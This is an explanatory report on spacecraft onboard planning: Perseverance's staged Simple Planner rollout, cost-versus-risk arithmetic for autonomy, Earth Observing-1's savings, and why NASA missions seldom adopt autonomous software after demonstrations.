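The Perseverance team could not test its planner on every day the rover might face, so it handed over control in stages and kept the old method ready. Between May 2023 and May 2024, the planner went from handling half an hour of dummy activities to rearranging whole days of driving and science. The full system, which the team calls Simple Planner, includes the planner on the rover and the tools that operators use on Earth.

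### Eight years from approval to use

Earlier Mars missions had turned down similar scheduling software. In 2007, engineers proposed two programs for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, one to pick targets for the instruments and one to schedule activities. The mission approved only the targeting program, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler and left it out.

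Perseverance had to get more done each sol than Curiosity. Parjan and Gaines report that Curiosity's activities took an average of 28% less time than allotted. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview*, Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) write that mission planners estimated Simple Planner would shorten Perseverance's main mission by about 70 sols. The project approved the idea in August 2015, began development in 2016, and hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing.

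In April 2020, ten months before landing, the mission paused work on the planner for two years. Operators may have had more urgent problems. Four months before landing, they still needed at least two hours to bundle a set of commands for uplink. The planner took over regular operations on 5 October 2023, more than two years later than planned. By then the team had hundreds of real Martian days to test it on, and operators knew the rover well.

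### Three trials on Mars

The team ran two large rehearsals on the rover's twin on Earth in 2022, and in the second the planner controlled a drive for the first time. It then ran three trials on Mars between May and July 2023, which Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes:

- The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. It started some early or late and aborted one that ran too long, and the team practised switching off its plan.
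- The planner worked around radio contacts, put the rover to sleep and woke it up. It also heated equipment, both while the rover was awake and while it slept. The activities were still dummies.
- The planner controlled the rover for a full sol of real engineering and science.

Engineers wrote these plans well in advance, so the trials showed that the software worked on the real rover, but not that an ordinary shift could write plans for it against a deadline. A rehearsal from 2 to 14 August tested whether staff could do this. They planned a sol under realistic conditions, ran the plan on the twin rover, and used the resulting data to plan the next sol. Some took part on their days off, because the real rover was still working. The team fully met every objective except continuing to heat equipment during the switch from one plan to the next, which it met only partly.

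On 25 August, operators began planning with constraints, such as time windows and dependencies, while a fixed master sequence still ran the rover. This gave them almost six weeks to practise before the planner started making decisions based on their constraints.

### Moving activities, then reordering them

The team released the planner's functions in two steps, called SP1 and SP2. SP1 could start activities earlier or later and let them take more or less time, but it kept them in the same order.

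Suppose a team schedules 90 minutes for a drive starting at noon and wants a picture taken afterwards, but the drive ends early, at 13:00. Under the master sequence, the rover would wait until 13:30 to take the picture. Under SP1, it can take the picture at 13:00 and go to sleep half an hour early, which saves energy for later sols. Under SP2, it can also use the half hour for an optional film of the sky, or change the order of activities within the operators' limits.

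After operators saw the planner follow their constraints and save energy, lifting SP1's restrictions became the top strategic priority for Simple Planner. By May 2024, the team had all the functions it wanted.

### Functions that stayed off

The flight software includes several other functions that the team has never switched on and does not plan to. One would have checked how much data an activity produces before scheduling it. Others would have aimed for a preferred time within a window, chosen between alternative versions of an activity, or paused an activity during a relay contact. Waldram's general reason is that they were not useful enough to justify the testing, new procedures and rehearsals. The team had already written the code, so most of what remained was work for people on Earth.

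A general function for lengthening activities is also turned off. Drives still get longer because the planner can start them early, and the rover then keeps driving until a time limit or a low battery stops it.

The team had planned a third release, which would have included pausing for relay contacts. It dropped that release after deciding that a "simpler" Simple Planner saved enough time and energy to meet the mission's objectives.

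Some of the rover's hardware is also poorly suited to a flexible schedule. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on and off puts extra load on the arm, so operators have to force the rover to stay awake across several activities. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, has a narrow temperature range and tolerates flexible heating poorly. Chien nevertheless reports that SHERLOC benefits from some flexibility. The planner can delay heating on a warm day, so the instrument is less likely to be too hot when it starts work.

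### Winning over the operators

More than 150 staff took part in a "flight school" in July 2023, which had seven live sessions and over ten hours of material. Teams also practised planning in tabletop exercises, without running the flight software. One exercise covered switching from the master sequence to the planner and back.

For about the first six months, each team had an extra member called the onboard planner (OBP) Chair. This person knew how the planner scheduled activities, helped check new plans, and used the rover's data to work out what it had done. The role was always meant to be temporary, and other engineers later took over its duties.

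Scientists worried that the new system would harm their observations, or that the team would spend its time investigating the planner's behaviour. From February to May 2023, the developers met the instrument teams every week to work through the changes. They told the scientists that the planner would adjust only the timing of activities, within windows the scientists set, and that the scientists would still decide what the activities were. An instrument team could narrow the window for any observation that had to happen at a particular time.

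The promise was accurate, but under SP2 the planner also decides whether an optional observation happens. Scientists seem to have accepted this. One was pleased when the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

The scientists were also less protective of their time windows than the developers had feared. At first, when the planning tool combined several requests, it allowed only the times that suited all of them. Hazelrig and colleagues write that this restriction felt "draconian", and that the instrument teams were willing to accept a looser rule that should work 99% of the time.

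Operators had to get used to a planner that often makes worse choices than a person would. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as operators allow, even if waiting would save energy. The developers taught operators to expect this and automated some energy-saving decisions on the ground. They also dropped an early idea of simulating many possible versions of each day before approving a plan. Operators now simulate the most likely version and deal with problems as they arise, relying on the rover's other protections if the day goes differently.

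Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that operators' trust in the planner can be fragile. Experienced operators recognise a simple command error and know how to fix it, but a planner failure can leave them feeling helpless. The developers concluded that operators tolerate this only because the benefits are large.

### Planning for a retreat

The team also wrote criteria for returning to the master sequence. Most of them concerned the people on Earth:

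- A ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day. If several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, the team would reconsider.
- The team would add up the workarounds each role had to use, weighted by their complexity and how long they would last. Too many could be a reason to go back.
- A problem in the simulator that left commands inadequately checked could also be a reason.
- Heating had the lowest threshold. The team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

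Keeping the old method available indefinitely would have meant training operators in two ways of working, and switching between them could have caused command errors. Before the rollout, the team therefore listed everything it did under the old method and looked for tasks Simple Planner could not handle. The team aimed for a version that covered every task adequately, even if some remained awkward.

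Drilling rock samples was the hardest case, and some people had said it would always be too complex and risky for the planner. The team first tried it on sol 942, eight sols after the planner took over. A position sensor tripped the fault protection, and a second attempt on sol 947 failed in a similar way. Both times the planner skipped the heating and waking time for activities that could no longer run, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours in each plan, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. The third attempt succeeded in a three-sol weekend plan that also had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that reaching the same point under the old method would have taken a sol of recharging and three more weekday planning cycles.

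### What happened in flight

| Up to | Plans | Sols | Scheduling runs | Activities | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 6,917 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 10,688 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
| December 2025 | over 400 | over 700 | not given | over 12,000 | over 20 km | more than 10 |

The January figures come from Waldram and the December figures from Chien. As of September 2025, no anomaly had forced the team to return to the master sequence. The team did use it from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. They still need it for software updates and in safe mode.

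Between the rollout and January 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, of which 25, or 16%, concerned Simple Planner. The team counted broadly, including problems with anything new in operations, and caught far more of them on the ground than on the rover. The share is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports the old method produced in a similar period.

Six of the 25 involved activities that failed or did not run as expected. Waldram attributes most of these, three and a half, to the heating data given to the planner, one and a half to the planner's flight software and one to a ground procedure. The halves come from a case with more than one cause. Scripts on Earth prepare the heating data, and people have to check the results by hand, which leaves room for mistakes.

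The planner has also prevented failures. Under the old method, activities failed eight times between sols 142 and 777 because equipment had not warmed up by the predicted time. On sol 1250, near the coldest part of the year, heating the arm took almost 30 minutes longer than expected. The planner waited, and the rover completed both the arm activity and a later drive. Verma and colleagues estimate that this saved two planning cycles.

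All of these results come from JPL staff who built or operate Simple Planner and have an interest in its success. Chien calls it "overwhelmingly successful". The counts of plans and sols need little interpretation, and a return to the master sequence would be hard to miss. Estimates of what the old method would have achieved are less certain. Hazelrig and colleagues judge that Simple Planner carried more risk than the old method at rollout and now carries about the same, but they show this as a position on a chart and give no failure rate.

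### Energy saved and energy wasted

Perseverance gets its electricity from the heat of decaying radioactive material, and the supply shrinks every year. In its first year, the planner saved about 10% of the electricity produced, mostly by letting the rover sleep more and heat its equipment less. This was more than 20% of the energy left after powering essential systems.

The rover could not use about half of the energy it saved. Its battery was often nearly full, and the planner then kept the computer awake to burn off the excess. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for all its driving in the same period.

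Much of the waste came from cautious planning on Earth. Operators still used a power model that overestimated consumption, so they requested less work than the rover could have done. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans up to September 2024, 35 ended with the battery more than 90% full, and only one ended below 80%. The lowest charge all year was more than 12% above the permitted minimum, a margin that would have powered almost two hours of driving. As of March 2025, the team still had three power models that gave different results.

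Optional activities partly solve this problem. Operators leave them out of the power model, so the model's energy estimates cannot rule them out, and the rover runs them if its actual battery charge allows. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the activities that operators requested directly.

The energy and time savings also let the rover start driving earlier and stop later, which added nearly 800 metres between October 2023 and September 2024, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive. Verma and colleagues note that the rover did relatively little long-distance autonomous driving in that period, partly because of difficult terrain. They also admit that nobody can accurately reconstruct the route the rover would have taken under the old method.

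### The five-hour goal

Simple Planner has not met its goal of five-hour planning. By January 2025, the team still needed 6.5 hours on average to plan the rover's next activities. In March, Hazelrig and colleagues reported an average of under six hours, but only for single-sol plans. They say planning had become an hour faster since the rollout, but they don't separate the planner's effect from that of better ground tools. Moffi and colleagues had tied the five-hour goal to the third release, which the team dropped.

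## Would more autonomy save money?

Simple Planner saved a lot of energy but less staff time than its developers had hoped. A mission has to pay its ground team for as long as the spacecraft works, so software that took over some of the team's work could save money. Managers have to weigh that saving against the price of the software and any added risk of losing the spacecraft.

### What people, spacecraft and antennas cost

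A control desk staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week. That takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, the desk costs $840,000 a year.

Idle spacecraft are also expensive. A spacecraft that costs $2.5 billion and works for ten years costs about $685,000 a day, whether or not it does anything useful. Amini and colleagues cite a study in which a test rover on Earth finished its campaign in 80% fewer sols when it received general goals instead of fixed sequences. Perseverance's gains on Mars have been much smaller.

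Antenna time is harder to price because missions can't simply buy more of it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (2023) found that demand sometimes exceeded supply by as much as 40%, and that NASA's own studies projected an excess of about 50% by the 2030s. Over five years, missions had received 8,500 to 15,000 fewer tracking hours than they requested. Crewed spacecraft come first. The network has no priority list for the rest, according to the Office of Inspector General, and mission managers negotiate the schedule with one another months in advance.

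Flights to the Moon make the shortage worse. OODA Loop, summarising another outlet's story, reports that science missions lost 1,585 antenna hours during the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, including 185 hours for the James Webb Space Telescope. Artemis II carried four astronauts in April 2026 and needed even more data, but it lasted just over nine days, compared with 25 for Artemis I. The shorter flight helped relieve the load, according to Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026).

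Howell (2026) reports in *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* that more than 40 spacecraft use NASA's Deep Space Network. The new antenna began work on 3 August, and NASA expects to finish the expansion in 2029 with one more in Australia. The inspector general found that the expansion's expected cost had risen from $419 million to $706 million. SpaceNews reported that Suzanne Dodd, who oversaw the network at JPL and managed Voyager, said of such problems in 2023 that "there's no money coming to overturn those challenges".

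Spacecraft that choose which data to send could ease some of the demand for antenna time. But missions negotiate for antenna hours, so a team that needs fewer mostly helps whichever mission gets them next, and its own budget may not change much.

### Two estimates for NASA as a whole

In a 2020 white paper, Amini and colleagues wrote that NASA's Science Mission Directorate had spent $2.4 billion on mission operations in ten years, in 2020 dollars. They calculated that running those missions 20% more efficiently would have freed $480 million for other work. The total probably covers only planetary missions, because it comes from a Planetary Society dataset on planetary exploration. If so, the possible saving would be larger with the directorate's Earth satellites and space telescopes included.

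The 20% is an assumption chosen to show the scale and is not based on what operators do. Spread over ten years, it comes to $48 million a year across all the missions in the total.

The white paper also cites a much bolder forecast by a NASA study group that the astronomer Carl Sagan chaired in the late 1970s. According to Amini and colleagues, the group's 1980 report predicted that by the year 2000 "Autonomous Mission Control" would cut operations costs to 1% of their 1975 level. The group's executive summary, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), makes the narrower claim that the cost *per mission operation* would fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

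Two other projections in the summary may explain such a large number. The group expected the cost of generating ground commands to fall by a factor of four, and spacecraft to perform 100 times as many elementary functions between commands. Together, these changes would cut the cost per function by a factor of 400. The total cost would fall much less, because the spacecraft would also be doing more. Performing 100 times as many functions at 1% of the cost each, for example, saves no money.

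The summary also cites a JPL estimate that machine intelligence could save NASA $1.5 billion a year by 2000, and warns that the true figure might be several times lower or higher. Planetary operations could have supplied only a small part of that, since they averaged $240 million a year on the white paper's figures, even in 2020 dollars. The group was considering all of NASA's work, including the analysis of data from Earth satellites. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous mission control has not arrived, though they think experience supports the prediction.

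### What Earth Observing-1 saved

The best-documented saving comes from Earth Observing-1, which NASA launched in 2000 to test cameras for photographing land. From 2004 it also ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that could detect an eruption or a flood in its pictures and schedule another observation.

Before that, scientists and engineers met every week to choose the pictures, one or two for each 90-minute orbit. A planner then worked out the satellite's turns, wheel speeds and transmissions, resolved conflicts by hand, and prepared the commands a day ahead. With the new system, people still ranked the targets. A planning program on the ground selected the pictures and scheduled the supporting activities, and a version of it on the satellite turned these goals into detailed plans.

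Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, give these annual costs:

| Work | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and writing sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Planning observations | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

The satellite's operations team estimated both columns role by role, assuming about 100 observations a week in each case. It based the "before" figures on actual spending where it could. The satellite then ran within the lower budget from October 2005 to February 2006, which is a useful but short check on the estimates. Part of the saving came from weekends, when the mission needed fewer operators because it no longer had to send up command files.

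Two other accounts give different amounts. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, report that the ground team's labour costs fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million a year. Steve Chien, who led the experiment, said mission costs had fallen from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, according to *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*. The three accounts may count different parts of the work, but they all put the cut between 53% and 60%. All three come from people who built or ran the system.

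The software affected only some of the mission's costs. An earlier estimate in SpaceNews put the extended mission at about $5 million a year, including data processing and customer service. A saving of $1.02 million is about 20% of that, the same share that Amini and colleagues assumed for planetary missions. NASA Earth Observatory reports a much steeper fall in the cost per image, from about $7,500 to less than $600, but that cost also falls when a team takes more images for the same money.

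It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the software on the satellite, because Sherwood and colleagues credit the flight and ground software together. The ground software took over choosing pictures and scheduling turns and transmissions, which an operator could automate without giving a spacecraft any new authority.

Their 2005 paper also claims a potential saving of $115.5 million over five years, of which only $7.5 million is labour. The rest is an estimate of extra scientific value. They priced images at $1,000 each, which made a year of ordinary observations worth $2.4 million, and then assumed that the software made the science ten times more valuable.

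They considered a factor of ten conservative because the satellite captured more than 100 times as many scientific events per megabyte sent to Earth. In tests on volcanoes, ice and floods, it had returned 837 megabytes instead of 97,350. This was a gain for a mission short of transmission time, but most of it came from leaving out data that scientists did not need, which does not make the remaining pictures worth ten times as much to them.

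### How much extra risk cancels the saving?

Suppose autonomy saves *S* dollars a year on a spacecraft worth *V* dollars, and raises the chance of losing it by *p* a year. The expected cost of the added risk is *pV* a year, so the saving disappears when

*p* = *S* / *V*

If autonomy saves $10 million a year on a $2.5 billion spacecraft, *p* is 0.4%, or one extra loss in 250 years of operation. The other cases below use the same formula. All the figures are invented except those for Earth Observing-1, whose mission cost just over $100 million.

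| Spacecraft | Value at risk | Saving per year | Added annual risk that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | $2.5 billion | $10 million | 0.4% |
| The same flagship, with a fifth of its value left | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Small satellite | $20 million | $500,000 | 2.5% |
| Earth Observing-1, at full cost | $100 million | $1.02 million | 1% |

A flagship's managers could not confirm from flight experience that the added risk is below 0.4% a year, because showing that with 95% confidence would require the software to fly for about 750 years without causing a loss. Perseverance's planner has flown for about two years. For the small satellite, 120 years would be enough, and a fleet of 60 could accumulate that in two years.

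Earth Observing-1's risk was probably well below its limit. The team ran the software on the data recorder's computer instead of the main one, so a failure would usually have meant losing only some pictures. The satellite had also completed more than 18,000 observations by 2005, when its original goal was 1,000, so NASA had far less than $100 million left to lose.

The calculation changes again for an old mission facing closure. The spacecraft's original price no longer matters, because NASA would get nothing more from the spacecraft by closing the mission. If its data are worth $12 million a year to NASA but operations cost $15 million, NASA should switch it off. If software cuts operations to $5 million, another year becomes worth $7 million more than it costs. NASA would then gain on average as long as the chance of losing the spacecraft that year stayed below 58%, even if any loss came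 on the first day. Chien said the savings on Earth Observing-1 had probably led NASA to extend that mission to October 2007.

### Development, extra science and separate budgets

The formula leaves out the cost of developing and testing the software. If that cost came to $40 million for the flagship, spread over ten years, the net saving would fall from $10 million to $6 million a year and the tolerable risk from 0.4% to 0.24%. A single $20 million satellite that saves $500,000 a year could never recover such an investment, but a large fleet might.

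Reusing software helps for the same reason. Sherwood and colleagues wrote in 2005 that extending their approach to fault protection would take more work up front to model the spacecraft, but that research projects had already produced much of the underlying software.

Extra science can be worth more than the labour saved. If the flagship's $2.5 billion buys ten years of observations, each year costs $250 million. Valued at that rate, 5% more science would be worth $12.5 million. Adding this to the net saving of $6 million raises the tolerable risk to 0.74%. The case for autonomy on an expensive spacecraft therefore depends heavily on how NASA values additional data. Most of the $115.5 million claimed for Earth Observing-1 depends on the same judgement.

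More autonomy could also reduce risk. A planner that prevents more losses than it causes would be worth having even if it saved no money.

Even when autonomy saves money overall, the people who pay for it may not receive the benefit. A mission pays for flight software mostly before launch, while the savings come years later in the operations budget. On Earth Observing-1, a NASA technology programme developed the software, and the satellite's operators got the savings. Amini and colleagues, who see institutional barriers as the main obstacle, suggested giving mission proposals a cost incentive to include autonomy. They also asked NASA to commission an independent study of how far autonomy could reduce operations costs and how much NASA would have to spend first.

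## Why do successful demonstrations seldom become standard equipment?

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that tested 12 new technologies in flight. Operators gave it goals instead of command sequences. The program planned how to meet them, carried out the plan, and used a model of the spacecraft's parts to diagnose both real and simulated failures. A timing error froze part of the software during the first run, and the team finished the test a few days later. *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (Frost, 2011) puts the program's total running time at 29 hours, while *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) gives 24.

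Frost, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, recalled that autonomy specialists had expected such software to be everywhere soon, but more than ten years after the launch he found that it was still not standard practice. By 2020, Amini and colleagues had concluded that demonstrations like Remote Agent do not lead to routine use on science missions. Engineers call the adoption of a demonstrated technology by ordinary missions "infusion".

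### Two programs on one spacecraft

Remote Agent's model-based approach survived for a while. Earth Observing-1 later carried Livingstone 2, a diagnostic program that used it, but that was another experiment.

Deep Space 1 also tested software that worked out the probe's position from pictures and planned its course corrections. The probe navigated this way for about three months without help from the ground. Later missions used onboard navigation to hit a comet, fly past asteroids and guide a spacecraft down to collect a sample. According to NASA's *Report of the Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team (ANDRAT)* (2024), the Deep Space 1 experiment let later teams propose the technique with confidence.

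They proposed it only where they had no alternative, though. Each of those missions used onboard navigation for minutes or hours around one event, and people on Earth navigated the rest of the flight. Both programs worked on the same probe, but only the navigation software did something later missions could not do from the ground. A planner like Remote Agent could make a mission cheaper or more productive, but most missions could manage without one.

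Frost also wrote that autonomous systems had succeeded whenever missions used them. He didn't mention DART, whose collision might have made a manager doubt that claim, even though DART's software mostly followed fixed commands.

### Three barriers

Amini and colleagues, most of whom worked at JPL, gave three reasons for the slow adoption.

One reason is that autonomy affects the whole spacecraft. NASA grades new technology on a nine-step readiness scale, which works well for a part like a camera detector. Engineers can test a detector in a laboratory, describe exactly how it connects to everything else, and move it up the scale one step at a time. Onboard planning software needs data about the whole spacecraft, so adopting it changes the design, the tests and the operators' work. Even after a successful flight, the next mission has to repeat most of that work.

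The second barrier is that institutions reward proven designs. NASA selects most of its planetary missions from competing proposals, and engineers choose parts and software that have flown before because reviewers see them as less risky. Missions therefore adopt new functions one at a time, if at all. This makes the first barrier worse, because a planner provides most of its benefits only when it controls many functions together. Frost warned that autonomy for short periods may be worse than none, since people who take back control have to work out what state the spacecraft is in and how it got there.

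Software that automates a single function has done better. AEGIS, a program that picks rocks for a rover's instruments to study, flew on Opportunity and then on Curiosity. It aimed Curiosity's laser at the kind of rock the scientists preferred more than 93% of the time, compared with 24% when the rover aimed blind. A poor choice wastes a few laser shots, and adding AEGIS doesn't require changing the rest of the rover's software.

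The third barrier is poor coordination between NASA's directorates, the large divisions that run science missions, human exploration and technology development. Each has its own budget and little direct reason to plan for the others, so they duplicate some work and leave some unfinished. NASA once tested technologies for later missions through the New Millennium Program, which began in 1995 and launched Deep Space 1, Earth Observing-1 and three other spacecraft. But by 2010, according to Frost, NASA had no long-term strategy for continuing to test spacecraft autonomy.

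Amini and colleagues also blamed culture, and quoted two earlier complaints. Carl Sagan's study group had called NASA's use of computer science and machine intelligence "conservative and unimaginative", and objected that the goals of individual missions dictated too many technology decisions. The other complaint, from work on ESA's OPS-SAT, a small satellite for trying out new operations software, was that projects settled "time after time" for reuse over innovation. Amini and colleagues presented this as experience from the 2019 mission, but the paper they cited dates from 2016, so the complaint came from designing the satellite, before it flew.

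Culture is a convenient explanation for people whose technology has been turned down. The white paper called for NASA to spend more on autonomy, and the Sagan group wanted more spent on machine intelligence. Their complaints about culture may still be right, but they don't show that the managers who refused the technology made a mistake.

### The case for refusing

NASA has flown successful missions for decades without much autonomy, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Navigating from the ground is also more accurate than navigating onboard. People on Earth can use the frequency shift of a radio signal to measure a distant spacecraft's speed along the line of sight to within 0.1 millimetres per second. They can measure its distance to within two or three metres. They can therefore deliver a probe to the Martian atmosphere with an entry-angle error of less than 0.1 degrees. NASA's navigation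 team found that no onboard system could match this accuracy, and that ground navigation had been successful for more than 50 years.

Onboard navigation can also require a camera that the mission doesn't otherwise need. If the software miscalculates the spacecraft's position and plans an engine burn from it, the error can end the mission. Managers have good reason to decline that risk when a ground team can do the job better.

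Competition for missions gives teams another reason to leave autonomy out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proposed mission would produce science worth $500 million and has a 20% chance of selection, so the proposal is worth $100 million on average. An onboard planner would add 5% to the value of the science, but it makes reviewers nervous and cuts the chance of selection to 18%. The proposal is now worth 18% of $525 million, or $94.5 million, so the team should leave the planner out. NASA's team lists the fear of failing a review among the highest risks that keep missions from adopting onboard navigation.

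The first mission to adopt an onboard planner pays for its development and takes most of the risk, while later missions get much of the benefit. Refusing can therefore be sensible for each mission but bad for NASA as a whole, because if every team refuses, nobody builds up the flight record that would reassure reviewers.

The record of success also leaves out missions that never flew, so it cannot show what NASA gave up by avoiding autonomy. Amini and colleagues give the example of a Venus lander, which teams had proposed several times over two decades without success. A lander on Venus survives only briefly, so one that could choose its own samples might return more science before it failed. Nobody knows whether that would have persuaded the reviewers.

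### What the risk classes permit

NASA does not expect every mission to be equally cautious. It sorts robotic missions and instruments into four risk classes, from A, which may accept the least risk of failure, to D, which may accept the most. NASA (2024) sets out the current rules in *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads*, a directive known as NPR 8705.4B:

| Class | Priority | Usual planned lifetime | Where the design must tolerate faults | Independent testing of flight software |
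|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | Over 5 years | Wherever a failure would defeat the mission's objectives, injure people or damage other property | Required for projects in NASA's top two categories |
| B | High | 3 to 5 years | Wherever a failure would threaten mission success, people or other property | Required for projects in NASA's top two categories |
| C | Medium | 1 to 3 years | Wherever a failure would threaten people or other property; the project decides about mission success | Only if the directorate selects the project |
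| D | Lower | Under 1 year | Wherever a failure would threaten people or other property | Only if the directorate selects the project |

The head of the responsible directorate chooses the class by weighing priority, lifetime, complexity and cost together. Lucy, a probe planned to last 12 years, is in Class B.

A Class D team may accept a higher risk of losing its spacecraft than a Class A team, but the rules on public safety, orbital debris and the contamination of other planets apply to every class. Flight software must meet the same engineering category in Classes A, B and C, and only Class D may use a less demanding one. The directorate may also accept more risk than Class D allows, which puts a mission outside the four classes, and the directive does not cover projects that NASA manages under its separate rules for research and technology.

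The criteria do not include how much a spacecraft decides for itself, but new technology counts towards complexity, and greater complexity points to a stricter class. Adding a planner could therefore push a mission towards the class where the planner's risks are least acceptable.

A mission's class letter is also a poor guide to how the project will behave. *Modernizing NASA's Risk Classification System*, by Leitner and Hyde, two engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes how a series of American weather satellites moved from Class A to Class B to contain its cost. The project kept most of its Class A practices, so the change was "mostly symbolic". The engineers also compared the class and lifetime of more than 40 missions launched since 2000, and found no evidence that the stricter practices made spacecraft last longer. Few missions in any class had failed early, so the comparison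 could easily miss a modest benefit. The engineers argue that NASA has often treated unfamiliar methods as risky in themselves, without asking what could go wrong and how likely it was. In a presentation on the same reforms, NASA described the differences between the classes as more psychological and cultural than quantitative.

### Do cheaper missions delegate more?

If fear of losing an expensive spacecraft were the main obstacle, cheap missions should use the most autonomy. Earth Observing-1, a Class C mission planned to last one year, fits this prediction. Its experimental software later ran the satellite's daily operations.

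Several smaller spacecraft seem to fit as well:

- IPEX, a ten-centimetre cube launched in December 2013, ran for just over a year with a planner that had also flown on Earth Observing-1.
- ASTERIA, a JPL space telescope about the size of a briefcase, had a planned mission of 90 days but worked for two years, until December 2019. JPL used some of the extra time for software experiments.
- OPS-SAT flew from December 2019 to May 2024. ESA let outside teams load their own programs onto it, with protected basic systems to fall back on if an experiment failed.
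- Starling, a group of four NASA satellites launched in July 2023, tested how a swarm could divide up observations. The satellites exchanged data by radio and adjusted what each one observed without waiting for the ground. The main mission lasted about ten months.

NASA and ESA flew IPEX, OPS-SAT and Starling to try out new technology, and JPL turned to experiments on ASTERIA after ASTERIA's main mission. These missions show that agencies like to test autonomy on cheap spacecraft, but not that ordinary cheap missions choose to rely on it. Frost found that NASA was averse to risk even on low-cost missions that had explicitly accepted a higher chance of failure, because people still saw failure as embarrassing.

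Cheap missions also have less money for the work that autonomy requires. According to NASA's presentation, Class A missions accept large cost and schedule overruns to bring technical risk as close to zero as possible, while Class D missions have little tolerance for overruns. A Class A team can therefore afford to test a planner thoroughly, but will hesitate to accept the risk that remains. Class D teams can accept that risk, but may not have enough money for the planner. Low-cost missions also get lower priority for antenna time, which makes it harder to check what the software is doing.

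Perseverance, one of NASA's most expensive missions, has the most heavily used planner on another planet. The project could pay for years of development, and it expected the planner to greatly increase what the rover could do each sol. On Earth Observing-1, a separate technology programme paid for the software. For both missions, having money to build and test the software seems to have mattered at least as much as the price of the spacecraft.

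A proper test would compare how many ordinary missions in each class use onboard planning. Leitner and Hyde's list gives each mission's class and lifetime but not its level of autonomy, so it can't settle the question.

### Choosing targets in 90 seconds

A more recent demonstration took place on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite launched in March 2024. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite was meant to choose its own targets. The satellite tilts its camera 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground it is about to cross. Onboard software looks for clouds, or for heat from a volcano or wildfire, and selects a target. The satellite then swings the camera back and photographs the target from almost directly above.

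All of this has to happen within 60 to 90 seconds, because the satellite passes over the ground at about 7.5 km per second. The camera normally takes minutes to transfer a picture to the processor, so the team considered transferring only some of the pixels or colours, and starting the swing before the software had finished its analysis. Timing tests before the flight showed that much engineering remained, and the team also had to compete with other users for time on the satellite.

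*Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports that CogniSAT-6 had used the method in orbit to avoid clouds by July 2025. It also reports that few spacecraft have instruments that can change direction fast enough. For most existing satellites, then, the obstacle to this kind of autonomy is hardware rather than managers' caution.

Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite, which measures greenhouse gases, already avoids clouds this way in routine operations because they spoil its measurements. A separate camera looks ahead, and the main instrument points at the gaps. Chien and colleagues describe the method as quite effective. Clouds are a frequent problem that software can solve in seconds, and a wrong choice loses one measurement. AEGIS has much the same advantages on Mars.

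NASA has planned more ambitious demonstrations in which several machines work together. CADRE, which NASA planned to send to the Moon in 2026, consists of three small rovers. Operators are to give them a shared goal, and the rovers are meant to divide up the work of exploring an area. Another project, FAME, is meant to coordinate measurements from many spacecraft, including observations of volcanic plumes. Both are technology demonstrations, so even if they succeed completely, the problem of getting the technology adopted on regular missions would remain.

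### What would persuade a flagship's managers?

A success on a small satellite proves that the software can run in space, on a slow computer and with real sensor data. It is weaker evidence that the software will work on a flagship mission, which has more instruments and more ways for activities to interfere with one another. Perseverance's developers, for example, needed more than the test methods used on Earth Observing-1 and IPEX.

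Remote Agent's flight was also far too short to rule out serious failures. Even if nothing had gone wrong in its 29 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of a serious failure would still have been 92% per day.

In 2024 NASA's navigation team set out what a more convincing demonstration would look like. A small spacecraft would leave Earth orbit, travel well beyond the Moon, and return to enter lunar orbit. The team preferred a somewhat larger craft to a tiny CubeSat, which might lack the power and fuel to recover from a navigation error. The spacecraft would have to:

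- navigate for at least a month without help from the ground, as long as conditions stayed within expected limits;
- work out its own orbit, plan its engine burns and carry them out;
- move from one phase of the mission to the next by itself, for example from cruise to the approach to the Moon;
- detect errors and recover from faults, including some that engineers introduce on purpose;
- send back enough data for people on Earth to compare its results with their own.

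The change from one mission phase to another matters because no spacecraft has made it using only onboard navigation. Deep Space 1 was supposed to go from cruise to a flyby this way, but it entered safe mode and did not get to try.

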